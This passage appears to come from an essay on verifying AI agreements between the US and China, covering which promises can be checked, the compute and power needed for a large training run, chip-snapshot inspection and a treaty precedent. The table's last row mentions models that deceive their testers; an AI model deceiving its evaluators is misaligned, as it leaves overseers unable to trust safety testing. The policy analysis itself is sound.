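| To make an open-weight model refuse certain requests | Yes, by downloading and testing it before anyone modifies it |
| To keep similar safeguards on a hosted service | Mostly, if the rival can get access to the service |
| To report every serious incident | Only partly, when a victim or another investigator finds one that the developer left out |
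| To limit the computing power used in training | Partly, because large data centres are visible but their work is not |
| Not to use a dangerous model internally | No, unless inspectors can enter the laboratory |
| To train a model that does not deceive its testers | No, and the developer may not know either |

Training a very large model is difficult to hide completely. At 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would need

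10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Including servers and cooling, each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, for a total of about 40 megawatts. Satellite images, power connections and chip sales can reveal a site of that size, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread the work over several sites.

To find out, inspectors would need records from the chips themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would later have to show inspectors a permitted training run that explained the snapshots. If a share f of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examined k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of them would be

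1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In a country with a million H100s, 29,000 would be 2.9% of the total, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of success after checking only 100 chips. This assumes that they know where all the chips are and that nobody can alter the records. Neither is true today, because smugglers have moved chips across borders and data centres do not run Shavit's system. Work on smaller models is even harder to detect, because a developer can fine-tune one on a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

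Sacks is right that neither country could now verify a complete limit on frontier development, but some useful promises can be checked, and some cooperation needs very little verification. If China fails to send a warning, for example, the US is no worse off than it was without the warning channel, as long as it has not relaxed its own defences. A country that stops training because of a false promise, however, may lose its lead.

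States that distrust each other have agreed to inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Missiles are large enough that inspectors could measure what left each plant, but a finished AI model fits on a portable drive. The US and China would therefore have a better chance of verifying an agreement on how developers use large data centres than one on where copies of a model have gone.
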